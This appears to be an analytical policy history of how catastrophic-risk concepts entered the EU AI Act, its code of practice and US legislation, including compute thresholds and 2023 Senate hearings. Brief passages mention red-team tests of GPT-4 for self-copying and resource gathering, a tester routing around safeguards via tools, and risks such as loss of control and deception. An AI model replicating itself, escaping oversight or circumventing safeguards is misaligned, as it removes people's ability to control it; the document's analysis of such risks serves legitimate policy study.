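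Italy joined France and Germany in writing a joint paper, which Reuters obtained. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reproduces the Reuters report. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails, and nobody would face sanctions at first. The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology, which was also the logic of the Commission's 2021 draft. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the law could then cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model inside it. The magazine suspected that France and Germany were mainly protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose backers included SAP and Bosch.

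Industry was divided over requirements for foundation models. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre, published a survey of positions on 1 December. Model developers in the trade association DigitalEurope opposed the two tiers, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. Smaller firms mostly buy models, and they would be responsible for whatever the developers were not. Yoshua Bengio called an exemption contrary to "the European values of protecting the public". The AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute, whose camps had disagreed over the pause letter, were again on the same side.

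The presidency sent national ambassadors a compromise on 28 November, for discussion on 1 December, according to Agence Europe. The final trilogue opened on 6 December. After 22 hours the negotiators had a provisional deal on AI models but were still arguing about police use of AI, Euractiv reported. They finished on 8 December, after 37 hours of talks by Breton's count (*Statement by Commissioner Breton*, 2023). The French, German and Italian governments reacted coldly to the result, and national governments kept trying informally to change the text during the technical work that followed.

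### What changed after 28 November

The compromise is an annex to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Council marked for limited distribution. It has the same structure as the final rules, and some of its sentences appear in them word for word. The differences between the two texts show what the negotiators settled in the last ten days or so.

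| | Presidency's note, 28 November 2023 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Enough by itself to trigger the strict rules | One of several criteria the Commission weighs |
| What a systemic risk threatens | Products, capital, services and "the society as a whole", including national security, public policy and public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
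| Who must evaluate models | Every developer of a general-purpose model | Only developers of models with systemic risk, who must also try to make the model misbehave |
| Stages at which risks count | Sale, deployment and use | Development, sale and use |
| How the Commission updates the threshold | Implementing acts, which national governments supervise | Delegated acts, which Parliament can also block |

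Two of the presidency's ideas came from the EU's own platform laws. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 treats 10,000 business users in the EU as one sign that a platform is a "gatekeeper", and the presidency used the same number. The Digital Services Act, also of 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess their "systemic risks". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), a legal analysis of the leaked deal, also found that it drew on both laws. So Brussels officials already knew the AI Act's term for large-scale danger, and no AI researcher had to supply it.

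The line on fundamental rights probably came from Parliament, since Article 28b had listed them and the presidency's definition had not. The change from national to public security seems to have been made for legal consistency, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

Adding "development" could matter a great deal, because a developer who must consider risks only from sale onwards can ignore what a model does inside the company. Someone worried about a model escaping during training or testing would want this word, but a drafter who wanted to cover the whole life of a product might also have added it.

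The Act kept the presidency's definition of "high-impact capabilities" unchanged, and part of that definition came from Britain. It covers capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), signed at the start of that month, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The British government had used this wording in its papers before the summit. The wording helps determine which companies must obey the strictest part of the Act, although Britain passed no AI statute of its own.

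### Which models each threshold would have caught

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kutterer at one point describes the unit as operations per second, but that measures a computer's speed. The Act counts the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by training more slowly. The adopted threshold, 10²⁵, is ten trillion trillion operations, and the presidency's was ten times higher.

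Most developers don't publish this number, so outsiders estimate it from hardware, training time and model size. The figures below are rounded estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, except for Inflection's, which the company announced itself.

| Model (2023) | Developer | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
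| Inflection-2 | Inflection | about 10²⁵ | On the line |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 2, largest version | Meta | 8 × 10²³ | No |

No model in the table reaches 10²⁶. GPT-4 falls short by a factor of about five, and Gemini Ultra, which Google announced on the day the final trilogue opened, falls short by a factor of two. If compute had been the only test, the strict rules in the presidency's version would not have applied to anyone.

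The business-user trigger would still have caught GPT-4. OpenAI announced in November 2023 that about two million developers were building on its platform, and if one in 200 of them was a registered business in the EU, that made 10,000. But this trigger measures popularity, so it would probably also have caught GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, and it could have missed an open model like Llama 2, because people who download a model don't have to register with anyone. Once the negotiators had moved business users to an annex of criteria, as Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported on 7 December, the compute threshold was the only automatic trigger left. A threshold that missed GPT-4 would then have been hard to defend. This is the most likely reason the negotiators chose the lower number, though they have left no public explanation.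 Kutterer reports that the figures under discussion ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁶.

The presidency's 10²⁶ had appeared in two earlier documents. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested 10²⁶ operations as an example of a simple cut-off for models that might be dangerous. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, academics, and members of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, whom Kutterer credits with the idea of regulating by compute. Jess Whittlestone, who had commented on the Commission's proposal in August 2021, was another author. On 30 October President Biden's executive order on AI set 10²⁶ as the threshold for reporting to the US government. This was probably the presidency's direct source, since the order came out four weeks before the presidency wrote its note. Campaigners in Brussels were also suggesting a compute threshold. RCG, a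 group that drafts proposals on advanced AI, gave negotiators a ready-made clause that defined frontier models this way but left the number to a benchmarking authority.

An idea from experts therefore reached the law within five months, through Washington and, as far as the record shows, without a hearing in Brussels. Experts at Stanford CRFM argued unsuccessfully for basing the upper tier on a model's demonstrated effect on society, measured for instance by its paying customers, and for leaving the exact threshold to the new AI Office. The final Act kept such measures only as supporting criteria.

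The threshold has aged roughly as its critics expected. Kutterer warned in January 2024 that it would become outdated because developers were learning to get better results from smaller models and better data. According to *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), a critique by the legal scholar Carey, about 25 models had passed the 10²⁵ threshold by 2025.

A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission's 2025 guidelines require this argument to be based on the model's capabilities. The presidency had included such an option in November 2023, for use "exceptionally".

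### Recital 110 and its ancestors

The first half of recital 110 is in the style of EU platform law, with its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on democratic processes and public security. The second half lists the risks that "international approaches have so far identified", and three documents from the previous five months account for nearly all of them.

The earliest is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made on 21 July (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The second is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which G7 leaders agreed on 30 October (CAIDP, *Hiroshima AI Process*). The third is the Bletchley Declaration.

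| In recital 110 | White House, July | G7, October | Bletchley, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower "barriers to entry" for weapons | Yes, without nuclear | Yes, with nuclear | No |
| "Vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Yes | Yes | Only cybersecurity in general |
| Control of physical systems | Yes | Yes, adding critical infrastructure | No |
| Models that make copies of themselves | Yes | Yes, adding "training other models" | No |
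| "Alignment with human intent" | No | No | Yes |
| Disinformation | Not in its list of risks | Yes | Yes |
| A chain reaction affecting "an entire city" | No | Yes | No |

The G7 code is clearly the main source for recital 110, and a copying error helps to prove it. The White House text refers to the "development, design, acquisition, or use" of weapons. The G7 version drops a comma and reads "design acquisition", as does the official text of recital 110 in the European Commission's edition. The G7 version also refers to barriers to entry "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". The EU drafters cut the non-state actors but kept "including for", which now makes little sense. The G7 code and the recital also share the odd phrase "an entire domain activity".

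The drafters took the recital's words about control from the Bletchley Declaration. Both texts mention deliberate misuse and then "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Such a long match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because people describe this subject in many different ways. The drafters left out the declaration's best-known phrase, "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

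The presidency's annex of 28 November on general-purpose AI has no such list. Kutterer, working from a compromise of 7 December that the website Contexte had leaked, describes a recital that does. Either somebody added the list in those nine days, or it was already in draft recitals that the presidency hadn't yet circulated. The Commission has not published its own drafts, so it is impossible to tell who copied it in.

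Whoever chose the source, the choice makes sense. The EU had taken part in both the G7 talks and the summit. France, Germany and Italy belong to the G7 and had also endorsed the declaration. They had rejected binding rules in mid-November, but they could hardly object to a description of the dangers that their own leaders had approved a few weeks earlier. The G7 code and the declaration were both voluntary. The recital isn't binding either, but it explains the purpose of Article 55, which is.

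### Who first wrote the list

The White House presented its list as subjects for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. In the spring of 2023 few people were running such tests for weapons or self-replication, and most of them worked for the developers or with their permission.

OpenAI described its tests of GPT-4 in the system card it published with the model in March 2023. Kutterer's list of risks from the card includes weapons proliferation, cybersecurity, disinformation, "risky emergent behaviors" and interactions with other systems, alongside ordinary problems such as bias and overreliance. A chemistry tester connected the model to other tools and got it to find risky alternatives to things that its safeguards would have blocked. The mention of "tool use" in recital 110 derives from experiments like this one.

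The item about copying has a more specific origin. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in California, test whether GPT-4 could gather money and computing power and set up copies of itself. The testers found the model ineffective at this. Paul Christiano, who founded the centre, later joined the British taskforce. When the G7 code appeared, Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* connected the code's wording to the centre's work. Kutterer points out that nobody had yet observed a model replicating itself in this way, so the danger was still hypothetical when the EU listed it.

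Researchers were writing similar lists that spring. In May Toby Shevlane, Bengio and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, acquiring weapons, AI development and "self-proliferation". The nine also include deception, political strategy and long-term planning, but the White House's seven companies did not commit to testing for these by name, possibly because a developer can more easily test whether a model helps with a known weapon than whether it is deceiving people.

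The recital's vocabulary came from experts, as the first account predicts, but not through testimony to legislators at a hearing. Testers working with a few companies came up with most of the items. The companies accepted them as a voluntary promise, governments copied the promise, and EU negotiators copied the governments. Events determined how quickly this happened, since no one could borrow from the summit or the G7 code before they existed.

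This history roughly fits AlgorithmWatch's suspicion that fear of catastrophe suits AI companies. The final text dropped Article 28b's requirements that developers use only training data checked for bias, involve independent experts in reducing risks, and meet energy standards, although their documentation must cover some of these subjects. In return, the makers of the largest models had to deal with dangers that they were already testing for. But the companies would have preferred neither set of duties. The developers in DigitalEurope also opposed the strict tier, and the governments that championed Mistral and Aleph Alpha tried to remove binding duties of both kinds.

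### How the list became a rulebook

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the Commission organised in 2024 and 2025 with more than a thousand participants, including the developers. Bengio, among the most prominent people warning about AI, chaired one of the working groups, which gave him more direct influence over the rules than any witness had. The code is voluntary, but Article 55 requires a developer that doesn't follow it to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

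The drafts of early 2025 required developers to assess certain selected risks in every case, but moved risks to fundamental rights and democracy to a second list for them to consider. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), who had negotiated the Act, protested to the Commission's vice-president for technology in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*. They wrote that assessing risks to rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary" and that this was "never the intention of the trilogue agreement". Brando Benifei had been one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, and Carme Artigas had led the talks for the Spanish presidency.

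They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models come under the strict rules with the question of which risks their developers must deal with. Capability matters a great deal in deciding which models are covered, but the Act expressly includes fundamental rights among the risks. If a widely used model began spreading discrimination or interfering with elections, it would be odd for the law to ignore this just because a weaker model could do it too.

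The code's drafters could also point to the text. Article 3 limits systemic risk to a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, and bias is older than GPT-4. Kutterer had noted in January 2024 that most of the risks on OpenAI's GPT-4 list had already turned up in smaller models. The phrase about high-impact capabilities was in the presidency's note of 28 November, when the definition didn't mention fundamental rights. The negotiators then added fundamental rights and kept the phrase, so the two sides in 2025 were in effect relying on wording from different weeks of the same negotiation. The late addition of fundamental rights supports Benifei and colleagues, but when their letter quoted recital 110 in a footnote, an ellipsis removed the passage on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication.

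The final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, but they decide for themselves whether they have found one. The negotiators who protested got part of what they wanted. Three of the four compulsory risks are ones that AI safety researchers had been warning about for years.

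OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, and Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and declined the ones on transparency and copyright. xAI's choice is the best evidence so far for the suspicion that duties about catastrophe can be less burdensome for a company than duties about the present, but it is only one company, and its owner has long talked about extinction.

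The duties have applied since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### A definition that moves

Lawyers have criticised the concept of systemic risk, on which both the threshold and the list depend. Kutterer calls the definitions tautological. A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, and a systemic risk is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, so the definitions don't establish which harms count. Developers might therefore contest their classification more often.

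Carey objects more broadly that the Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law and leaves it to the companies that create the risk to resolve it. Carey argues that companies will tend to choose risks they can measure, and gives the demotion of fundamental rights in the draft code as an example. The compute threshold, by contrast, is precise but may measure the wrong thing. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations could be dangerous inside a power grid, while a larger one might do no harm.

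The main reply is that a fixed definition would have been out of date within a year or two. The European Commission explains systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", so the category changes as models improve. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and its scientific panel can point to a dangerous model below the threshold. One of Carey's examples supports this reply. EU fishing rules once fixed the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape, following the science of the day, but biologists later concluded that catching the large fish was doing the damage. An exact rule for AI would have had the same weakness, and the science of AI is younger.

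Flexibility doesn't answer Carey's complaint about who decides, however. Who decides depends on how closely the AI Office checks the developers' own assessments, and its power to punish bad ones is only four months old. The 10²⁵ threshold, which negotiators settled on in December 2023, may be the first part of the definition to change. The European Commission's guide for developers, *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, notes that it is "currently under review".

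## The US defence bill as a route into law without a hearing

Congress put the term "existential risk" into the U.S. Code in December 2022, a year before negotiators in Brussels settled the AI Act. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act went from introduction to signed law in exactly six months, apparently without a hearing. That makes it a good test of whether a warning about catastrophe needs a hearing to become law. Congress has also passed several other AI measures in defence bills, some after hearings, and comparing the act with them helps show how unusual it was.

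### From June to December 2022

Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 June 2022. It had unusually good prospects in committee because Peters chaired the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which would consider it, and Portman was the committee's senior Republican. Portman was about to retire from the Senate, so he had only until January 2023 to get it passed.

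Within two weeks Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican in the House, was trying a faster route. By 5 July he had drafted an amendment that would have added the text to the House's defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (2022) repeats the senators' definitions of existential and catastrophic risk word for word. Members had submitted more than 1,000 amendments, and the Rules Committee, which decides what the House may debate, typically lets fewer than half through, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *House NDAA Amendments Face Rules Committee Scrutiny* (2022). The committee can block bipartisan proposals too. In June 2026 it blocked one for a new energy security bureau at the State Department, Picon (2026) reported in *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*.

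Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate House version on 28 July. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists the bill's referral to a subcommittee the next day as its last action.

The Senate committee took up its bill on 3 August. Hill Heat's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, Hazard Eligibility and Local Projects Act* (2022) reproduces the agenda, which listed the bill among many others. The senators adopted a rewritten text from Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and approved it by voice vote.

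The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), lists no hearing between the bill's introduction and the August meeting in its section on legislative history. Senate committees usually mention hearings in that section, so it is fairly safe to conclude that nobody testified on this bill. The committee held a hearing on AI's risks in March 2023, after the act had become law.

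The full Senate never took up the bill on its own. LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) shows that the committee sent it to the Senate, with the written report, on 13 December. The House had already passed its main provisions as part of the defence act on 8 December, five days before the committee's official explanation of why the country needed the law came out.

The Senate hadn't finished its own defence bill, so negotiators used a draft of it that already included many amendments, according to the Foundation for Middle East Peace's *The FY23 NDAA Middle East Related Elements*. They put the result into a water projects bill that was already moving between the two chambers. A supporter told the House that it ran to nearly 4,000 pages (Congressional Record, 2022). It also carried the year's intelligence, foreign affairs and Coast Guard bills. The House passed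 it by 350 votes to 80 and the Senate by 83 to 11, and President Biden signed it on 23 December.

The negotiators left no public account of who asked for the catastrophic-risk provisions, but they must have started from the committee's version, or something based on it, rather than from Green's amendment. The enacted text has the definition of existential risk that the committee adopted in August and its requirement of a new assessment every ten years, and Green's July draft has neither.

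### The people and reports behind the bill

Experts influenced the bill mostly through written work. The committee's report cites a 2021 survey of catastrophic risks by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, as its source for the idea that abuse of AI might pose a catastrophic risk. It also cites *Global Trends 2040*, a forecast published in March 2021 by the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior US intelligence analysts. The council wrote that technology could both create and reduce existential risks, and it listed "runaway AI" first, ahead of engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war.

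Brad Carson and Mike Rogers had quoted the same passage in August, which is some evidence that the citations in the December report weren't just decoration that staff added after senators had made up their minds. Carson was a former congressman and under secretary of the Army, and Rogers a former chairman of the House intelligence committee (not the Alabama congressman of the same name, who was then the senior Republican on the armed services committee). In *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*, an opinion piece for the defence news site Breaking Defense, they urged Congress to pass the bill that year. They argued that the health department prepares for pandemics, NASA tracks asteroids and the State Department works on arms control, but nobody had ever assessed all these dangers together.

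Carson and Rogers seem to have had little influence on the bill's content. They wrote after the bill was public, and the part they praised most was a review of whether the government could keep functioning after a global disaster. They called such planning the country's "last line of defense". The negotiators removed the review. Carson and Rogers could still have helped persuade somebody to include the rest in the defence act, though the text would not show it. Carson later became president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards.

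The Federation of American Scientists, founded by physicists from the atomic bomb project, also backed the bill. Its *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* compared the $16 trillion that Covid-19 had cost the United States with the $65 billion that the White House thought was needed to help prevent the next pandemic. It argued more briefly that an AI algorithm that finds cures for drug-resistant infections could help a terrorist find a strain that resists those cures.

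The bill doesn't seem to have been well known even among its supporters, who used different names for it. The federation called it the Global Catastrophic Risk *Preparedness* Act, while the committee's press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, called it the Global Catastrophic Risk *Mitigation* Act.

The same press release is the best evidence of what motivated the sponsors. Portman said that Covid-19 had shown there were "deadly risks over the horizon" for which the country was unprepared. This supports the view that events prompted the legislation, though here the event was Covid-19 rather than ChatGPT. The pandemic had just killed a million Americans, so senators no longer had to explain why their colleagues should plan for unlikely disasters. Experts contributed by extending the list of risks from pandemics to dangers that nobody had experienced.

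The account based on money and access is harder to test. The cover of the committee's report names eight staff members, but such pages routinely list senior staff and don't show who drafted the bill or whom they consulted. The donors' fellowship programme in Congress was only just starting that year, so its fellows probably had little to do with a bill from June. Companies had little reason to lobby against the bill. The committee found that it had no regulatory impact, and the Congressional Budget Office found that it imposed no mandates on private firms.

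### How the text changed, and where AI went

The three versions are the bill Portman and Peters introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022); the committee's rewrite, which the U.S. Congress published as the reported bill; and the law as it appears in the U.S. Code.

| | Introduced, June | Committee, August | Law, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Existential risk" means | "the risk of human extinction" | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" | As in the committee's text |
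| "Global catastrophic risk" covers events that | harm, set back or destroy civilisation | harm, set back or destroy civilisation | harm or set back civilisation |
| Who assesses the risks | The president, through a new interagency committee | The president, through the same committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency |
| How often | Once | Every ten years | Every ten years |
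| Review of plans to keep the government running | Yes | Yes | No |
| Response strategy | Due within a year | No deadline | No deadline |
| Names AI | No | No | No |

The committee made mostly minor changes to the bill, but the negotiators cut it back. They moved the main responsibility from the White House to a department that already deals with disasters. They also removed the Director of National Intelligence and the National Intelligence Council from the list of officials required to take part, although the council's forecast was one of the two sources the committee had cited to show the law was needed.

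The law also put less emphasis on extinction. Both Senate versions defined "global catastrophic and existential threats" as threats that could destroy civilisation or lead to human extinction. Under the law's definition, they need only be capable of causing the systemic failure of critical infrastructure or significant harm to civilisation. The law kept the separate definition of existential risk and still requires the department to assess that risk.

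The bill used the term "emerging technologies" from the start, so drafters did not water down an earlier reference to AI. The first version ends its list of examples with "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", and nobody changed that phrase between June and December. AI appeared only in the material around the bill. The press release warned of "AI systems gone awry", and Portman spoke of "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence".

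Portman had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he probably chose deliberately to use a general phrase instead of naming AI. The press release doesn't explain why. A general phrase also covers engineered viruses and inventions that don't exist yet, and the Federation of American Scientists argued that new technologies are hard to forecast. There may also have been a tactical reason, because naming AI in a bill gives other committees grounds to claim jurisdiction over it. Whatever the reason, senators could vote for this bill without taking a position on whether AI might cause human extinction.

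### What the government has done with it

The act mainly requires the assessment and a strategy for feeding, sheltering and protecting people after a catastrophe. The assessment must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and, where feasible and credible, separate estimates for each threat. The strategy must be an annex to existing federal emergency plans, and planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed and that the armed forces may be too busy to help. The Department of Homeland Security must then test the strategy in an exercise.

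The department and FEMA asked a research centre that RAND runs for the government to prepare the assessment, focusing on six threats: asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, supervolcanoes and AI. The law names the first five. AI replaced "emerging technologies", and biotechnology became part of the chapter on pandemics. Officials, rather than legislators, therefore made AI a specific focus under the law, after ChatGPT's release.

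The assessment was due by 23 December 2023. The department published it about ten months late, in late October 2024, judging by the date of a commentary by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2024, in *Global Existential Risks*). *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) found that AI could amplify other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics. It also found that AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and perhaps end in "human disempowerment", in which people lose control over their own future.

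They gave no probability for any of this. The estimates for other threats show why:

| Threat | Estimated likelihood | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid large enough to devastate the globe | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Largest class of volcanic eruption | About once in 15,000 years | Incomplete geological record |
| Nuclear war this century | From negligible to more than 80% | Weapons' direct effects well understood |
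| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues also could not determine with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change in the coming decade. They expected the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to increase.

RAND's involvement matters to the argument about donors because RAND was an Open Philanthropy grantee. The assessment's acknowledgements thank Jason Matheny for advice and Jeff Alstott for connections to other scholars. But an author serving a donor's interests would not be expected to call the evidence thin and decline to give a number, as the assessment does.

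The assessment lists pausing AI development until safety protocols are in place, an option that no legislature had adopted. The pause appears in a table of ways to reduce each risk, next to developing safer systems and keeping the ability to roll a system back, but it isn't among the recommendations. Those are milder, and are for more research, better planning and more international dialogue.

The same table shows a problem with applying the act to AI. For five of the threats, Willis and colleagues suggested responses after the event, such as food stockpiles or evacuation. For AI they wrote that response and recovery were "not applicable", because nobody knows what course the catastrophe would take. Half of the act is about planning for response and recovery. It was designed for hazards that the government can't prevent, whereas almost everything useful that people can do about AI has to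 happen before a catastrophe.

Progress on the response strategy is difficult to judge because the law sets no deadline for it, although the first draft gave the president a year. The exercise is due only within a year of the strategy being added to the emergency plans. President Trump threatened for much of 2025 to abolish FEMA, which shares responsibility for the strategy. The next assessment isn't due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but too long for AI, because the models that existed when RAND wrote its chapter are already obsolete.

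### Other AI provisions in defence acts

Four other measures took the same route. Each defence act covers the following fiscal year, so Congress passed the one for 2019 in 2018.

| Defence act | AI provision | Hearings beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2019 | National Security Commission on AI | Several on AI and on China's technology |
| Fiscal 2021 | National AI Initiative Act | Several in the House Science Committee |
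| Fiscal 2025 | Policy of human control over nuclear weapons | None specifically on the clause, as far as is known |
| Fiscal 2026 | Pentagon committee on future AI, including artificial general intelligence | One in 2025 that discussed the subject, before a committee that can't write laws |

The AI commission came first. In January 2018 a House armed services subcommittee heard from three think-tank experts about China's pursuit of new technologies. Its chair, the New York Republican Elise Stefanik, introduced a bill to create the commission that March, and Congress included it in the defence act it passed that summer. This is close to what the first account predicts, since the member who chaired an exploratory hearing introduced a bill within weeks. But the subject was competition with China. The commission was to advise on how the United States should develop AI for its security, though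 it also had to consider how military AI might make a conflict escalate.

The better-known hearings of 2018 had less to do with the commission's creation. The House Oversight Committee's information technology subcommittee held three sessions called "Game Changers" in February, March and April. Its chair, Will Hurd of Texas, and senior Democrat, Robin Kelly of Illinois, heard from researchers and companies, then federal agencies, then policy specialists, including Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. Stefanik's bill was public before the third session. Hurd and Kelly published their conclusions in September, a month after the commission was established in law, and concentrated on jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use.

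The AI Index (2021) found that mentions of AI in the congressional record in 2019 and 2020 were more than triple those of the previous Congress. The House Science Committee had already taken up the subject in June 2018, when two of its subcommittees heard from Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most valuable work better than people. In June 2019 the full committee held a hearing on AI's effects on society, at which Clark testified again. The committee's leaders introduced the National AI Initiative Act in March 2020, and negotiators attached it to the defence act. President Trump vetoed the defence act over matters unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

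In this case the hearings came before the act, and one witness had raised the kind of AI that worries people most. The act doesn't mention it. It funds research, sets up an office to coordinate that research and tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The agency's guide, published in January 2023, goes further and advises developers to stop work safely where catastrophic risks are present until they can manage them. As with RAND's assessment, Congress gave general instructions and the people who carried them out added catastrophic risk.

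Of the four clauses, the nuclear one has the clearest expert origin, though the commission was at most one early influence on it. The commission's final report, in March 2021, recommended a public commitment that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon adopted a similar policy in 2022. In 2023 a bipartisan group in Congress proposed a stricter rule, which would have banned spending on any launch without meaningful human control. Congress chose instead to state in the defence act of December 2024 that it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

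The act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee by April 2026 to study where advanced AI is heading, including towards artificial general intelligence, and how to govern it. The committee must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. In June 2025 the House select committee on China had heard testimony about such systems from Clark, by then at Anthropic, and others. That testimony may have helped bring about the requirement, but defence officials and members of the armed services committees had many other sources on the subject by then.

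All five measures, counting the 2022 act, assign tasks to the government or state its policy, and none restricts what AI companies may build. Bargaining between committees over the defence bill probably explains this better than the presence or absence of hearings, since one determined chair can often keep a measure out. In late 2025 House Republican leaders, with support from much of the industry, wanted the bill to override state AI laws. Nvidia opposed a rule in the Senate's version that gave American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Negotiators left out both provisions, although both had far more powerful backers than Portman's bill.

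## Why the US hearings of 2023 and 2024 produced bills but no law

Congress used the defence bills to give officials new tasks on AI, but not to regulate AI companies. In open hearings in 2023, several of the best-known people in AI asked senators to regulate the industry. Two of their requests were to require developers to have a licence for the most powerful models, and to have the government make sure that models don't help people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Senators from both parties wrote both ideas into proposals, but Congress has passed neither.

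### The licence that Altman asked for

"A year ago we couldn't have had this hearing," Josh Hawley said on 16 May 2023, because the technology hadn't yet reached the public (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press). Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the hearing with Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology. The remark directly supports the account that credits events, because Hawley was one of the two people who called the hearing.

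In his opening statement, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three specific rules, Altman was much firmer. He wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass set tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results.

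Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the threshold would be. Altman thought training compute was the easiest measure, though the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and to help create novel biological agents. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by OpenAI staff and others, suggested a specific compute figure.

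The other witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines, with power to recall a product afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new regulator and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, which was also the European Commission's approach in 2021. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, couldn't understand her opposition to a regulator. He argued that nobody may simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and that an agency smarter than Congress "should be easy to create". The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham and the Democrats Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporting the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing.

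Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, couldn't picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI, and she noted that a rule on labelling AI-generated images didn't need one. Altman agreed and said licences were for later systems, on the way to artificial general intelligence, and not for what models could do at the time. OpenAI was therefore asking for a restriction that would have had little effect on it in 2023.

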